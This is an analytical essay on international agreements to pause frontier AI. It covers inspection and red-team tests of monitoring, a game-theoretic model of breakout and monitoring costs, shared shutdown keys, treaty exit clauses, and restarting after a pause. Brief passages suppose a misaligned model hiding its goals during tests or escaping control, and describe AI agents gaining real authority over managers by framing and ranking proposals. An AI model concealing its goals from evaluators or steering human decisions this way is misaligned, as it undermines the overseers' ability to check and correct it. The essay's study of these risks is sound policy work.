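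Ambiguous results make the problem worse because inspectors would want to look more closely, and they cannot forget any secrets they read. An AI system that did the same work could have its memory erased. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation and only then demand a narrow investigation or a temporary shutdown.

A country might also worry that the monitoring equipment contained a hidden transmitter or a way to sabotage its chips. Both sides could agree on a simple published design and take apart a random sample of the devices. This would not work as well for advanced chips, because nobody knows how to examine all of a chip's billions of transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Ordinary measurements can also leak secrets. If a sensor measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second, an expert can sometimes recover data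 from the model it is running. Less detailed readings are much safer, but inspectors learn less from them.

The conflict is most severe for the military. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in shipping containers, which both sides would inspect and seal before the owner moved them to secret locations. The containers would keep sending proof that nobody had opened them. But a rival might set off several small earthquakes and work out a container's location from the times its sensors detected them. The proposal is speculative, and Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of serious effort would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

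### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspectors begin with a country's own declarations and check whether they are accurate and complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras that reveal tampering and compares buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms. During arms control visits, officials from the inspected country accompany the inspectors. Inspectors could use all these practices in data centers. American and Soviet engineers developed verification equipment together during the Cold War, so rivals can cooperate on the technology even while they distrust each other.

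The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspections. An international AI inspectorate would probably also depend on American and Chinese intelligence, and each country might withhold evidence to protect its sources.

A missile counts toward a treaty limit wherever it is, but a chip can switch between legal and illegal work within a day, so inspectors have to monitor what chips do as well as count them. Enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors detect long afterward, while a finished calculation leaves no such trace. Someone who steals a finished model can copy it and run it on ordinary AI chips, whereas a stolen bomb design still requires uranium. The compute needed to train a given model has also tended to fall by two thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb.

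Nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods, while governments have paid close attention to advanced AI only since about 2023. Better methods can make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues note that advances in missile verification helped lead to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

### What would show that verification works

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programs. Attackers would then try to defeat the system, an exercise known as red teaming, before anyone manufactured it at scale. The attackers would need the skills and resources of a state, because an agreement between great powers must work against a state that cheats.

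For example, the attackers could operate a monitored data center for a series of one-week trials. In some weeks they would hide a forbidden training run among the declared work, and the inspectors would not know which weeks. If the inspectors caught 29 out of 29 hidden runs, that would be good evidence that they can catch at least 90 percent of such attempts, because with a lower success rate they would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching all 29. The attackers should then learn how they were caught and try again, as a real cheater would.

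Inspectors can also report violations when every party is complying. If they checked 100 data centers a month and wrongly reported a violation at 1 percent of them, they would make about one false accusation a month. Governments might stop taking the reports seriously, or one of them might leave the agreement over a violation that never happened.

A separate trial could test the search for hidden sites. A government could secretly set up sites with 100, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 chips on its own territory and invite another country's intelligence agencies to find them. The agencies might refuse, since the results would reveal how well they can spy. If they agreed, negotiators could use the results to choose a training limit. Suppose the agencies found the 1,000-chip site but missed the 300-chip one. A cheater with 300 chips would need about three months to reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but more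 than two and a half years to reach a limit of 10²⁵, so the higher limit would give the agencies much longer to find the site.

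## Whether the parties would keep the agreement

Discovering a secret project helps the other party only if it can still respond and wants to. Suppose the United States pauses while China secretly continues, and China would overtake it in nine months. If inspectors discover the project after three months and American companies need two more months to restart, the United States restarts while it is still ahead. If the discovery takes ten months, China is already ahead. The response window is the time a party has to act before the other's breakout becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan works out how this window changes during a pause and how long both countries would want to keep their promises.

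### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering work behind new models, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion:

Follower's monthly progress = R + δ(F − F_B)

Here F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and R is the follower's own research. R grows as the follower gets more compute and as better models speed up its work. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6 percent in Gan's main example, and stops when the follower catches up with the leader.

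This example holds R constant for simplicity. The follower is 30 points behind, gains 1 point a month from its own research, and closes 13 percent of the gap each month through diffusion. At first it gains 4.9 points a month, so if it has been keeping pace with the leader, it is about six months behind. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less to copy. After six months, the gap is about 10 points and diffusion adds only 1.3 points a month. The follower needs about 12 months in all to catch up.

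Gan's main example also has a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. He took both figures from the AI Futures Project and fitted R and δ to them, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than a finding.

In Gan's model, a follower that starts cheating later catches up sooner, because compute keeps doubling every six months and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years does so in 5.74 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models is the same as on the first day.

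### How much monitoring both countries would pay for

Gan uses the same payoffs for both countries. A country gets 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, like those in the first two-developer table. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

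If the chance of a timely discovery is p, cheating has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2p. Keeping the agreement has a payoff of 2.5, so a country complies when p is at least 32 percent. Gan assumes that discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of one within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). It reaches 32 percent when m is 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring that the countries need.

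Monitoring that yields m discoveries a month costs each country 27m, in the same units as the payoffs. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. This limits the rate to 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month, which is enough only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each country will pay |
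|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost the countries more than the pause is worth to them. Before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because racing each other is also a stable outcome.

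Deterrence in this model also leaves a large danger, because a government that cheated despite a 32 percent chance of discovery would succeed about two times in three. To cut its chance of success to 10 percent, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring from the start. That would cost each of them about 5.2, more than three times what they gain from the pause. The agreement therefore protects much less against a reckless government than against one that weighs its chances as Gan does.

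### What would change the date

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and he says that no evidence guides some of them. His variations show how much the date depends on these choices:

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
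| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of the control in a race, instead of half | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

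In the example, halving the monitoring cost makes the agreement last almost to the end of the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. Gan simulates a follower that does as much safety research as the leader and finds that this removes about a third of the remaining risk of catastrophe. He applies the same reduction to the 10 percent risk he had assumed for a mutual pause, which raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The requirement to match safety research lasts only as long as the agreement, so a country that breaks out of it loses the benefit.

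Near-equal rivals have much less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months and takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter. Halving the cost would let an agreement between these two begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can start only if a small lead is harmless, and not if a six-month lead is decisive.

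The actual gap between the United States and China may be closer to these cases than to the main example. In the main example, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, which would put China at about 6 percent. If Chinese companies use their compute as well as American companies do, the closest of Gan's variations is one in which cooperation lasts until month 8.

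Of the numerical assumptions, the cost of monitoring matters most, because varying it fourfold changes the result from no agreement to one that lasts almost three years. The dates for a follower that cheats all depend on the more basic assumption that overtaking a frozen rival is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 as planned and still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches top-expert AI first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. A temporary lead matters if the follower can use it immediately, for example to disable the leader's computers.

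### Could a five-year pause hold?

The pause in the AI 2040 proposal lasts from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. If compute doubled every six months for all five years, the time the follower needs to catch up would fall to roughly one month. Under Gan's rule, both countries would then pay for enough monitoring only if it cost at most about a sixth of what he assumes.

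AI 2040, however, projects slower compute growth. Its supplement, quoted in Tom Davidson's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, gives a yearly increase of 26 to 100 percent for those years, while Gan's assumption amounts to 300 percent. In Gan's example, cooperation ends once compute has grown about ninefold. At the slower rates, that would take three to nine and a half years, so the pause might last its full term.

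Other features of the plan shorten the window. Companies publish their research, and by 2040 China has more than half as much compute as the United States, so the two countries are nearly equal. The pause also begins with AI at the level of top human experts. Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an uncontrolled acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. Compute grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, which would make the acceleration roughly 600 times as fast, so a year's progress could take less than a day. These figures are as speculative as Gan's, but if they are roughly right, inspectors who needed a month to confirm a violation would be far too late.

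Governments can also abandon an agreement openly. *Plan A* gives a deal a roughly even chance of surviving ten years. If the risk is the same every year, a five-year pause has about a 29 percent chance of failing this way. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author of the plan, rates this a bigger danger than secret projects. It gives those projects about a 20 percent chance of overtaking the deal or coming close enough to force the parties to act. Better inspections would help with secret projects but would do little if a new president no longer wanted a pause.

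### Limits based on breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, which gave other governments time to respond. The deal collapsed after the United States left it in 2018, not because Iran had secretly evaded the inspectors.

An AI agreement could work backward from a response time in the same way. Negotiators would decide how long they need to detect a violation and respond, then limit chips and models so that a well-funded violator would need longer than that to reach a dangerous capability. That capability might be fully automating AI research or helping someone make a biological weapon. A target of two or three years would leave room for error, because governments could still act if the true figure turned out to be one year.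 A one-year target might leave them only four months.

An agreement could leave a violator a more capable model to start from if it allowed fewer chips, or it could allow more chips if it removed the best models. By Gan's equations, going from one end of his scale to the other would take about 32 months instead of 18 if compute stopped growing at the start. A violator with a quarter of that compute would need about 63 months.

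The limits would have to change over time. If someone published a training method that made every chip three times as effective, the 32 months would shrink to about 18, and officials would have to reduce the permitted number of chips or withdraw a model. Limiting AI is harder than limiting uranium was, because a capable model speeds up work on the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a country enrich the rest. The limits might also have to be set below today's frontier, and companies would resist destroying the weights of their best products. Even if they did destroy them, anyone could start from the best models with public weights, which are only six to eight months behind the frontier.

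Davidson leans toward a similar approach for the early years of a slowdown. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better algorithms. This would limit how fast AI could accelerate if the deal collapsed. However, a shortage of compute may push developers away from large models whose reasoning people can read and toward more efficient designs that are harder to monitor. Secret projects could also obtain new algorithms more easily than chips. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would start without the extra chips, because adding them later would be much easier than destroying them.

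### Which responses are credible

A threat deters a violator only if the other country would carry it out. In Gan's example, that country would resume development because it values racing at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. But Gan also runs the example with the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause has a 2.3 percent chance. With those risks, the leader would rather let its rival go ahead than join the race. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

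If full-speed development instead has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would restart immediately. The pause is then worth much less, and at the assumed monitoring cost, cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins. A government can therefore credibly threaten to resume development when it fears the race enough to want a pause but would still be willing to race again. Governments that take the danger most seriously would need another response.

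The restart must also be quick. Friedman notes that private companies own the American laboratories and data centers, Congress controls spending, and courts can hear challenges. He raises these as obstacles to adopting Plan A, but they could also delay a restart. In Gan's example, each month of delay ends cooperation about four months earlier.

A government can announce sanctions in a day, but they may take years to weaken an economy, and a country that needs six months for a breakout will have finished by then. Sanctions are more useful before a breakout, for example when a country refuses an inspection. American sanctions on China would also hurt American companies, so pressure to lift them would begin at once.

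Sabotage could work within days. A state might hack a rival's training run to corrupt it, or cut off power to the data center. If every government expected sabotage, a secret project would look less attractive. But the attacker must know where the chips are, and a hidden site may be disconnected from the internet. A covert attack that only degrades a training run is less likely to start a war than a missile strike, but the attacker may not know whether it worked. A government might also decide that attacking a nuclear power was too dangerous, even if the attack would succeed.

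Shared shutdown keys would prepare the response in advance. An earlier proposal by the Center for a New American Security, described in Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), would make data centers periodically renew a license to keep their chips unlocked. Plan A would give the key to the rival:

1. American companies build their new data centers in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada.
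2. The chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the other country.
3. If China finds that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centers. The United States can do the same to China.
4. Both countries fall back on smaller stores of chips, which they set aside in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal.

The locations are meant to reduce the violence involved in destroying the chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the United States could not defend a site in Mongolia, so when it left, it would destroy its own chips to keep China from seizing them. At a more distant site, the two countries might fight over the chips, or China might decide that destroying them was not worth the effort.

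The keys could still fail technically. A violator might secretly disable the locks, or copy its model and algorithms to other chips before the shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers and can't be shut off at a single point. The arrangement is also harder with three parties. If only the United States could reach some of Europe's data centers and only China could reach others, neither country could shut down all of Europe's compute alone.

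Davidson worries most about whether a government would use its key. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first. Here the same fear could stop it from punishing a violation, because its rival would destroy its data centers in return. The plan also lets each side destroy the other's chip factories and robots, since a violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat could mean destroying most of both economies.

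China would have an additional reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation. Under Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. The reserve stores would be 80 percent American and 8 percent Chinese. If China punished a violation, its compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. If the United States punished a Chinese violation, it would lose the same share of its economy but regain its old advantage, so its threat is more believable than China's.

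A government might also use its key for another purpose. The discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* includes a scenario in which China shuts everything down because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. Another concern raised there is that experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show whether missiles are in the air. A president would probably wait before destroying much of the economy on the advice of a divided panel.

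Threats to take smaller steps would be easier to believe. Withholding the messages from one suspicious data center for a week would do little harm, and the owner could turn the chips back on if the suspicion proved wrong. An agreement could list several such steps, each with a deadline for the accused country to explain itself. The steps would take time, so they suit an agreement that allows months for a response, but not one where a violator could finish in days.

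### Countries outside the agreement

Even if the United States and China kept their promises, a country that never joined the agreement could continue developing AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could contain such a country if its members, including the United States, China, and key suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, controlled the supply of advanced chips.

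Members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders, as in MIRI's draft treaty, and would check that nobody used the coalition's data centers remotely for forbidden training. Chips that outsiders already owned would gradually break down or become obsolete. The treaty's ban on research would apply to members' citizens anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to avoid it would risk arrest.

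To encourage countries to join, the coalition would let new members use its data centers for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could lose access to export markets for their AI services. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, it would face the draft treaty's escalating penalties. Not every member would have to help impose these penalties, since the treaty text from If Anyone Builds It requires members either to assist reasonable measures against outsiders or not to impede them.

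This argument is strong for countries that start with few chips and cannot make their own, but weaker for a country that already has several thousand. Fithian's estimate for training GPT-6 Astra comes to about 15 million chip-days, which would take a country with 5,000 similar chips about eight years. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same training started three years later would take less than four months, or about five months if a tenth of the chips failed every year.

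The ban on research would probably slow these gains, and MIRI's team thinks a country with little compute would need many years to catch up with the coalition through better algorithms. But the team concedes that few people can advance the frontier, so an outsider that recruited even some of them could gain a lot. The coalition would offer former AI researchers paid work in safer fields, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

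MIRI's examples from nuclear history give mixed support. After North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, most of the world imposed severe sanctions, but the country kept the weapons. Repeated sabotage delayed Iran's program without ending it. Delay was valuable in both cases, but it would be much less reassuring if a single success could be fatal, as MIRI believes it would be with superintelligence.

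A country outside the agreement could also break up the coalition without achieving superintelligence. If members learned that it was close and doubted that they could stop it, some might leave the pause and join the race. Members might secretly move forbidden research to a country without inspectors. Companies bound by the rules would compete with foreign ones that were not, and would press their governments to leave. Small countries might stay out because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies.

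The coalition's control of chips may weaken as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China did not appear to change China's effort to build its own AI industry, so access to the coalition's compute might also fail to persuade a country that wanted to be independent. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that putting enforcement features in more American chips may lead more foreign governments and companies to look for suppliers elsewhere, including in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. For now those suppliers would still depend on ASML's machines and a few memory makers, so the coalition could stop them if the Dutch and South Korean governments agreed, though each could ask for something in return.

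## How a pause ends and what can be undone

A country that fears a project outside the agreement will want to be able to leave. But if leaving is easy, the other members have less reason to accept limits themselves, because they cannot rely on that country for long. If it is hard, the limits may continue after researchers have dealt with the danger that justified them, which would delay the benefits of better AI. Ending a pause too soon could let someone build a system that nobody can control.

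*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens an agreement's limits once the parties meet it, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. In the paper's example, the NATO countries and China cap the compute that anyone may use for a training run. None of them can switch off another's chips, so the main consequence for a country that breaks the agreement is damage to its reputation.

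### How earlier treaties end

Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties signed between 1922 and 2017. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly specify what happens when one country wants to leave early:

| Treaty | Terms for leaving | Who has used them |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | After about 14 years, two years' notice without a reason, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan |
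| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea, though other countries dispute its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Notice citing extraordinary events | The United States |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | After four years, one year's notice | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | After three years, one year's notice | The United States, twice |

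A ban on biological weapons has no natural end, since nobody expects the weapons to become safe. Most supporters of an AI pause want it to be temporary, so they would need a clause on how it ends, which they could not model on these treaties.

### Choosing a condition

Finke judges each possible condition by four tests, ranked by importance. First, it should be accurate, meaning that it reflects the real danger even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Second, it should preserve sovereignty by giving a government that changes its mind about AI a lawful way out. Third, it should be verifiable, leaving no doubt about whether the parties have met it. Finally, it helps if earlier treaties provide a successful precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

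| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit clause | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Expert consensus or technical milestones | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

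Without an exit clause, the limits end only when every party agrees. Such agreement would be some evidence that the danger had fallen, but a single country could prolong a pointless pause by refusing to agree. A treaty that forbids leaving can also collapse. *AI 2040* says that even a well-run indefinite halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, according to a passage quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*.

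A fixed term is easy to verify, but it can end too early. Companies that expect no renewal can prepare for a rapid restart, and lobbyists know when to press governments. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that time alone is a poor measure of progress. If researchers had paused AI before the invention of the transformer, they might have had to discard most of their safety work when it arrived. The post puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 percent with a crude one that caps compute without protecting safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that going from a crude slowdown to a well-run one helps more than going from no slowdown to a crude one.

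Withdrawal for extraordinary events gives each country the most freedom, because the country itself decides which events qualify. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. A government leaving an AI pause could cite a rival's suspected secret project without proving that it existed.

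Under the consensus option, a council of experts would decide when to relax the limits. It could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits, and recommend relaxing them once they made little difference to that chance. (Finke's wording reverses this test, apparently by mistake.) Governments might reject the council's answer because they were either more or less cautious than its members, or because they cared more about unemployment.

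The council could instead judge whether a technical milestone has been met, such as a mathematical proof that a system meets certain safety requirements. Many developers consider such proofs unattainable. An easier milestone might require a model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful content. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. In a later public challenge, several people found such a method within five days, so a pause that ended after the first test would have ended too soon.

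The incident condition has the opposite problem, because someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, so the condition would also need to exclude minor ones. A joint global project would let its members slow down without fearing one another, but if the restart depended on it, any essential country could block the restart by staying out. MIRI's researchers, as Finke quotes them, would require such a project, strong controls on misuse, and an "established consensus" that alignment methods work. These requirements would be hard to meet together, so the pause would probably be long.

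### Setting the conditions later

Nobody can yet write an accurate condition for relaxing the pause, so Finke would let the parties write it after the pause begins. The limits would take effect immediately and last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

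Finke takes the idea from the protection of the ozone layer. Governments committed themselves to research in 1985 and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than ozone disappears, so he would begin with the limits and leave only the conditions for later.

A government that wants to resume development could defeat the plan by rejecting every proposed condition, refusing an extension and waiting for the five years to run out. Finke's example has 33 signatories, the 32 NATO members and China. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting the conditions, the chance that all of them would accept is only about 18 percent. He suggests a smaller group could decide instead, though the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to it.

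Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. In his example, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond as the new site opened. If the agreement required a year's notice, the member would have to wait another eight months.

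This reasoning depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes a limit so high that a training run needs a large data center. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 320 chips would be enough for a three-month run, and a country might install them in weeks. Four months would then be too long for a member that feared an outsider, although the other members would still want plenty of warning before another member left. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

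### What the law says if a treaty does not

If the parties agreed on no exit terms, the default rules would come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties. The United States is not one of them but accepts parts of the convention as binding, according to a reference article also titled *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Three of its articles matter most here:

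- Article 54 lets a country leave under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 56 applies when a treaty has no terms for leaving. A country may then leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The text published by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organization of Asian and African states, requires at least twelve months' notice.
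- Article 62 lets a country leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain.

Finke thinks Article 62 would most likely apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the draft agreements already include provisions for outsiders, so a government could hardly claim it had not foreseen one. The duty not to train would not change either, though keeping it would be riskier. A government that expected to fall behind would probably leave anyway, and the law would mainly affect how other countries responded.

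North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that explicit terms can also cause disputes. A country leaving the treaty must give three months' notice and describe the events it "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests" (quoted by the Acronym Institute). Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the notice was meant to give the UN Security Council time to act.

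North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period. According to NTI, the general view is that the withdrawal took effect that April, after a full three months. But the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* finds no definitive legal opinion on the withdrawal, and Finke reports that the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

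Other governments could not agree on a response. China and Russia blocked a Security Council statement, according to the Acronym Institute. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* reports that Russia, Britain and the United States, which administer the treaty's formalities, disagreed about North Korea's status. An AI agreement could prevent the same maneuver by requiring a country that suspends its withdrawal notice to restart the full notice period.

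### The jump after a pause

During a pause, companies may accumulate chips, better training methods and ideas that the rules prevent them from trying. If governments lifted the limits all at once, companies could use everything immediately. Under the estimate in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, in which each tenfold increase in compute makes the acceleration about five times as fast, a five-year pause would have these effects:

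| Yearly growth in compute | Total growth in five years | Time for what would have been a year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3 times | 5 months |
| 100% | 32 times | 1 month |
| 300% | 1,024 times | 3 days |

The first two rates span the range that AI 2040 projects for the late 2030s, and the third is Gan's assumption. The estimate is rough and becomes less reliable when compute grows a thousandfold.

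The first new model could also be very different from the last one that researchers studied. If compute doubles and training methods become 1.5 times as efficient each year, then after five years without frontier training, a company could train a model with the equivalent of 243 times the compute. Safety methods that worked on the old model might fail on the new one.

Governments could instead raise the limit threefold at a time, which would take five steps. With six months of testing after each, the process would last two and a half years, and researchers could stop it if a model behaved dangerously. Finke also prefers gradual increases. Under his cap, companies could use better training methods throughout the pause, so governments would only have to release the 32-fold growth in compute, which would take four steps.

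A gradual restart still leaves the chips in place, so a country could skip the remaining steps. A misaligned model might also hide its goals during the tests. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says his greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Smaller steps give regulators more chances to notice a mistake, but cannot help if the evidence appears only after a model has escaped control.

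### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

AI 2040 proposes destroying the new data centers and falling back on reserve chips if the deal collapses, in order to prevent such a jump. Kokotajlo gives the example of companies that are one year from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033, the additional chips might shorten that to a month, and destroying them is meant to restore the lost time.

Countries that host the data centers would gain power over them, so the United States and China would not be the only ones able to destroy them. Kokotajlo expects complicated negotiations over who could destroy what, and suggests that Mongolia might accept the sites partly for this influence. A host could also threaten to use this power in an unrelated dispute.

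A war over Taiwan could trigger the clause even if nobody had broken the rules on AI. An end to inspections could also trigger it, even if the cause were innocent. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China might reject the arrangement for fear that an unstable American president would use it.

Kokotajlo wants the destruction of data centers to be so economically damaging that no government would resort to it over a tariff. But governments might also hesitate to destroy them when they should. He imagines a new American president who resumes the AI race after real progress on alignment. Other countries doubt that the alignment work is finished but think things will probably go well, so they do not destroy the data centers. Kokotajlo considers this better than today's situation because governments would have had years to study the danger, but a 10 percent chance of catastrophe might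 not persuade them to wreck their own economies.

Davidson also expects companies to resist, and notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips. He suggests letting AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to stop a mistake.

### Knowledge is harder to reverse than hardware

If training methods had become ten times as efficient by the time the deal failed, the reserve chips could do ten times as much as before the deal. Negotiators could compensate by making the reserves a tenth as large, but they would have to keep adjusting them as methods improved. The old balance of power would not return either. Davidson points out that China would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology.

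Some knowledge is of little use without hardware. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, destroying the data centers would make most of the new methods much less useful until someone rebuilt the centers. Davidson would encourage methods that need a lot of compute, and would design chips and software to work well only with each other.

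Davidson prefers to start a slowdown with better algorithms instead of more chips. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but objects that people "can't really uninvent algorithms", so each advance permanently raises what AI can do. A chip buildup is physically easier to reverse, but governments may never be willing to reverse it.

### What would be hardest to undo

A company can end a voluntary pause within days, and a treaty that only caps training leaves the chips ready for use. The hardwired pause would take longer to reverse because owners would have retired their training-capable chips. Factories could make such chips again with much of the same equipment, but companies would have to wait for them and install them before resuming large training runs. That delay would reduce the danger of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but it would also keep members from responding quickly to an outsider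 that had kept its old chips.

Destroying factories, as AI 2040's clause allows, would be much harder to undo than changing what they make. Publishing research is even harder to reverse, since governments cannot take back a method that thousands of people already know. Plan A therefore combines reversible hardware measures with an irreversible research policy.

New institutions could also make a pause last longer than it should. Staff at the organization Finke proposes might depend on the limits for their jobs, and companies with approved models would benefit from keeping out competitors. The organization's five-year term offers some protection, because it would need the governments' agreement to continue.

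A joint global project might be the hardest institution to dissolve. Finke expects it could become powerful relative to any single member, and assumes everyone else would remain under the original limits. The project could then resume frontier development while the pause continued for all its potential rivals, and its members would have little reason to let those rivals resume too.

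## Handing decisions to AI systems

People can lose control to AI systems without anyone deciding to hand it over, whereas a joint global project would exist only if governments decided to create it. Suppose a research manager must approve every large experiment and has time to investigate ten proposals a week. If her staff send her ten, she can investigate them all and decide for herself. If AI agents send her 1,000, she can investigate only ten and has to judge the rest by the agents' own descriptions, even though her title and the approval rules haven't changed.

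In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and makes the proposals. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that an AI system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still sign off. A manager could investigate only the most important proposals, but if the AI system also ranks them, it influences which ones she examines.

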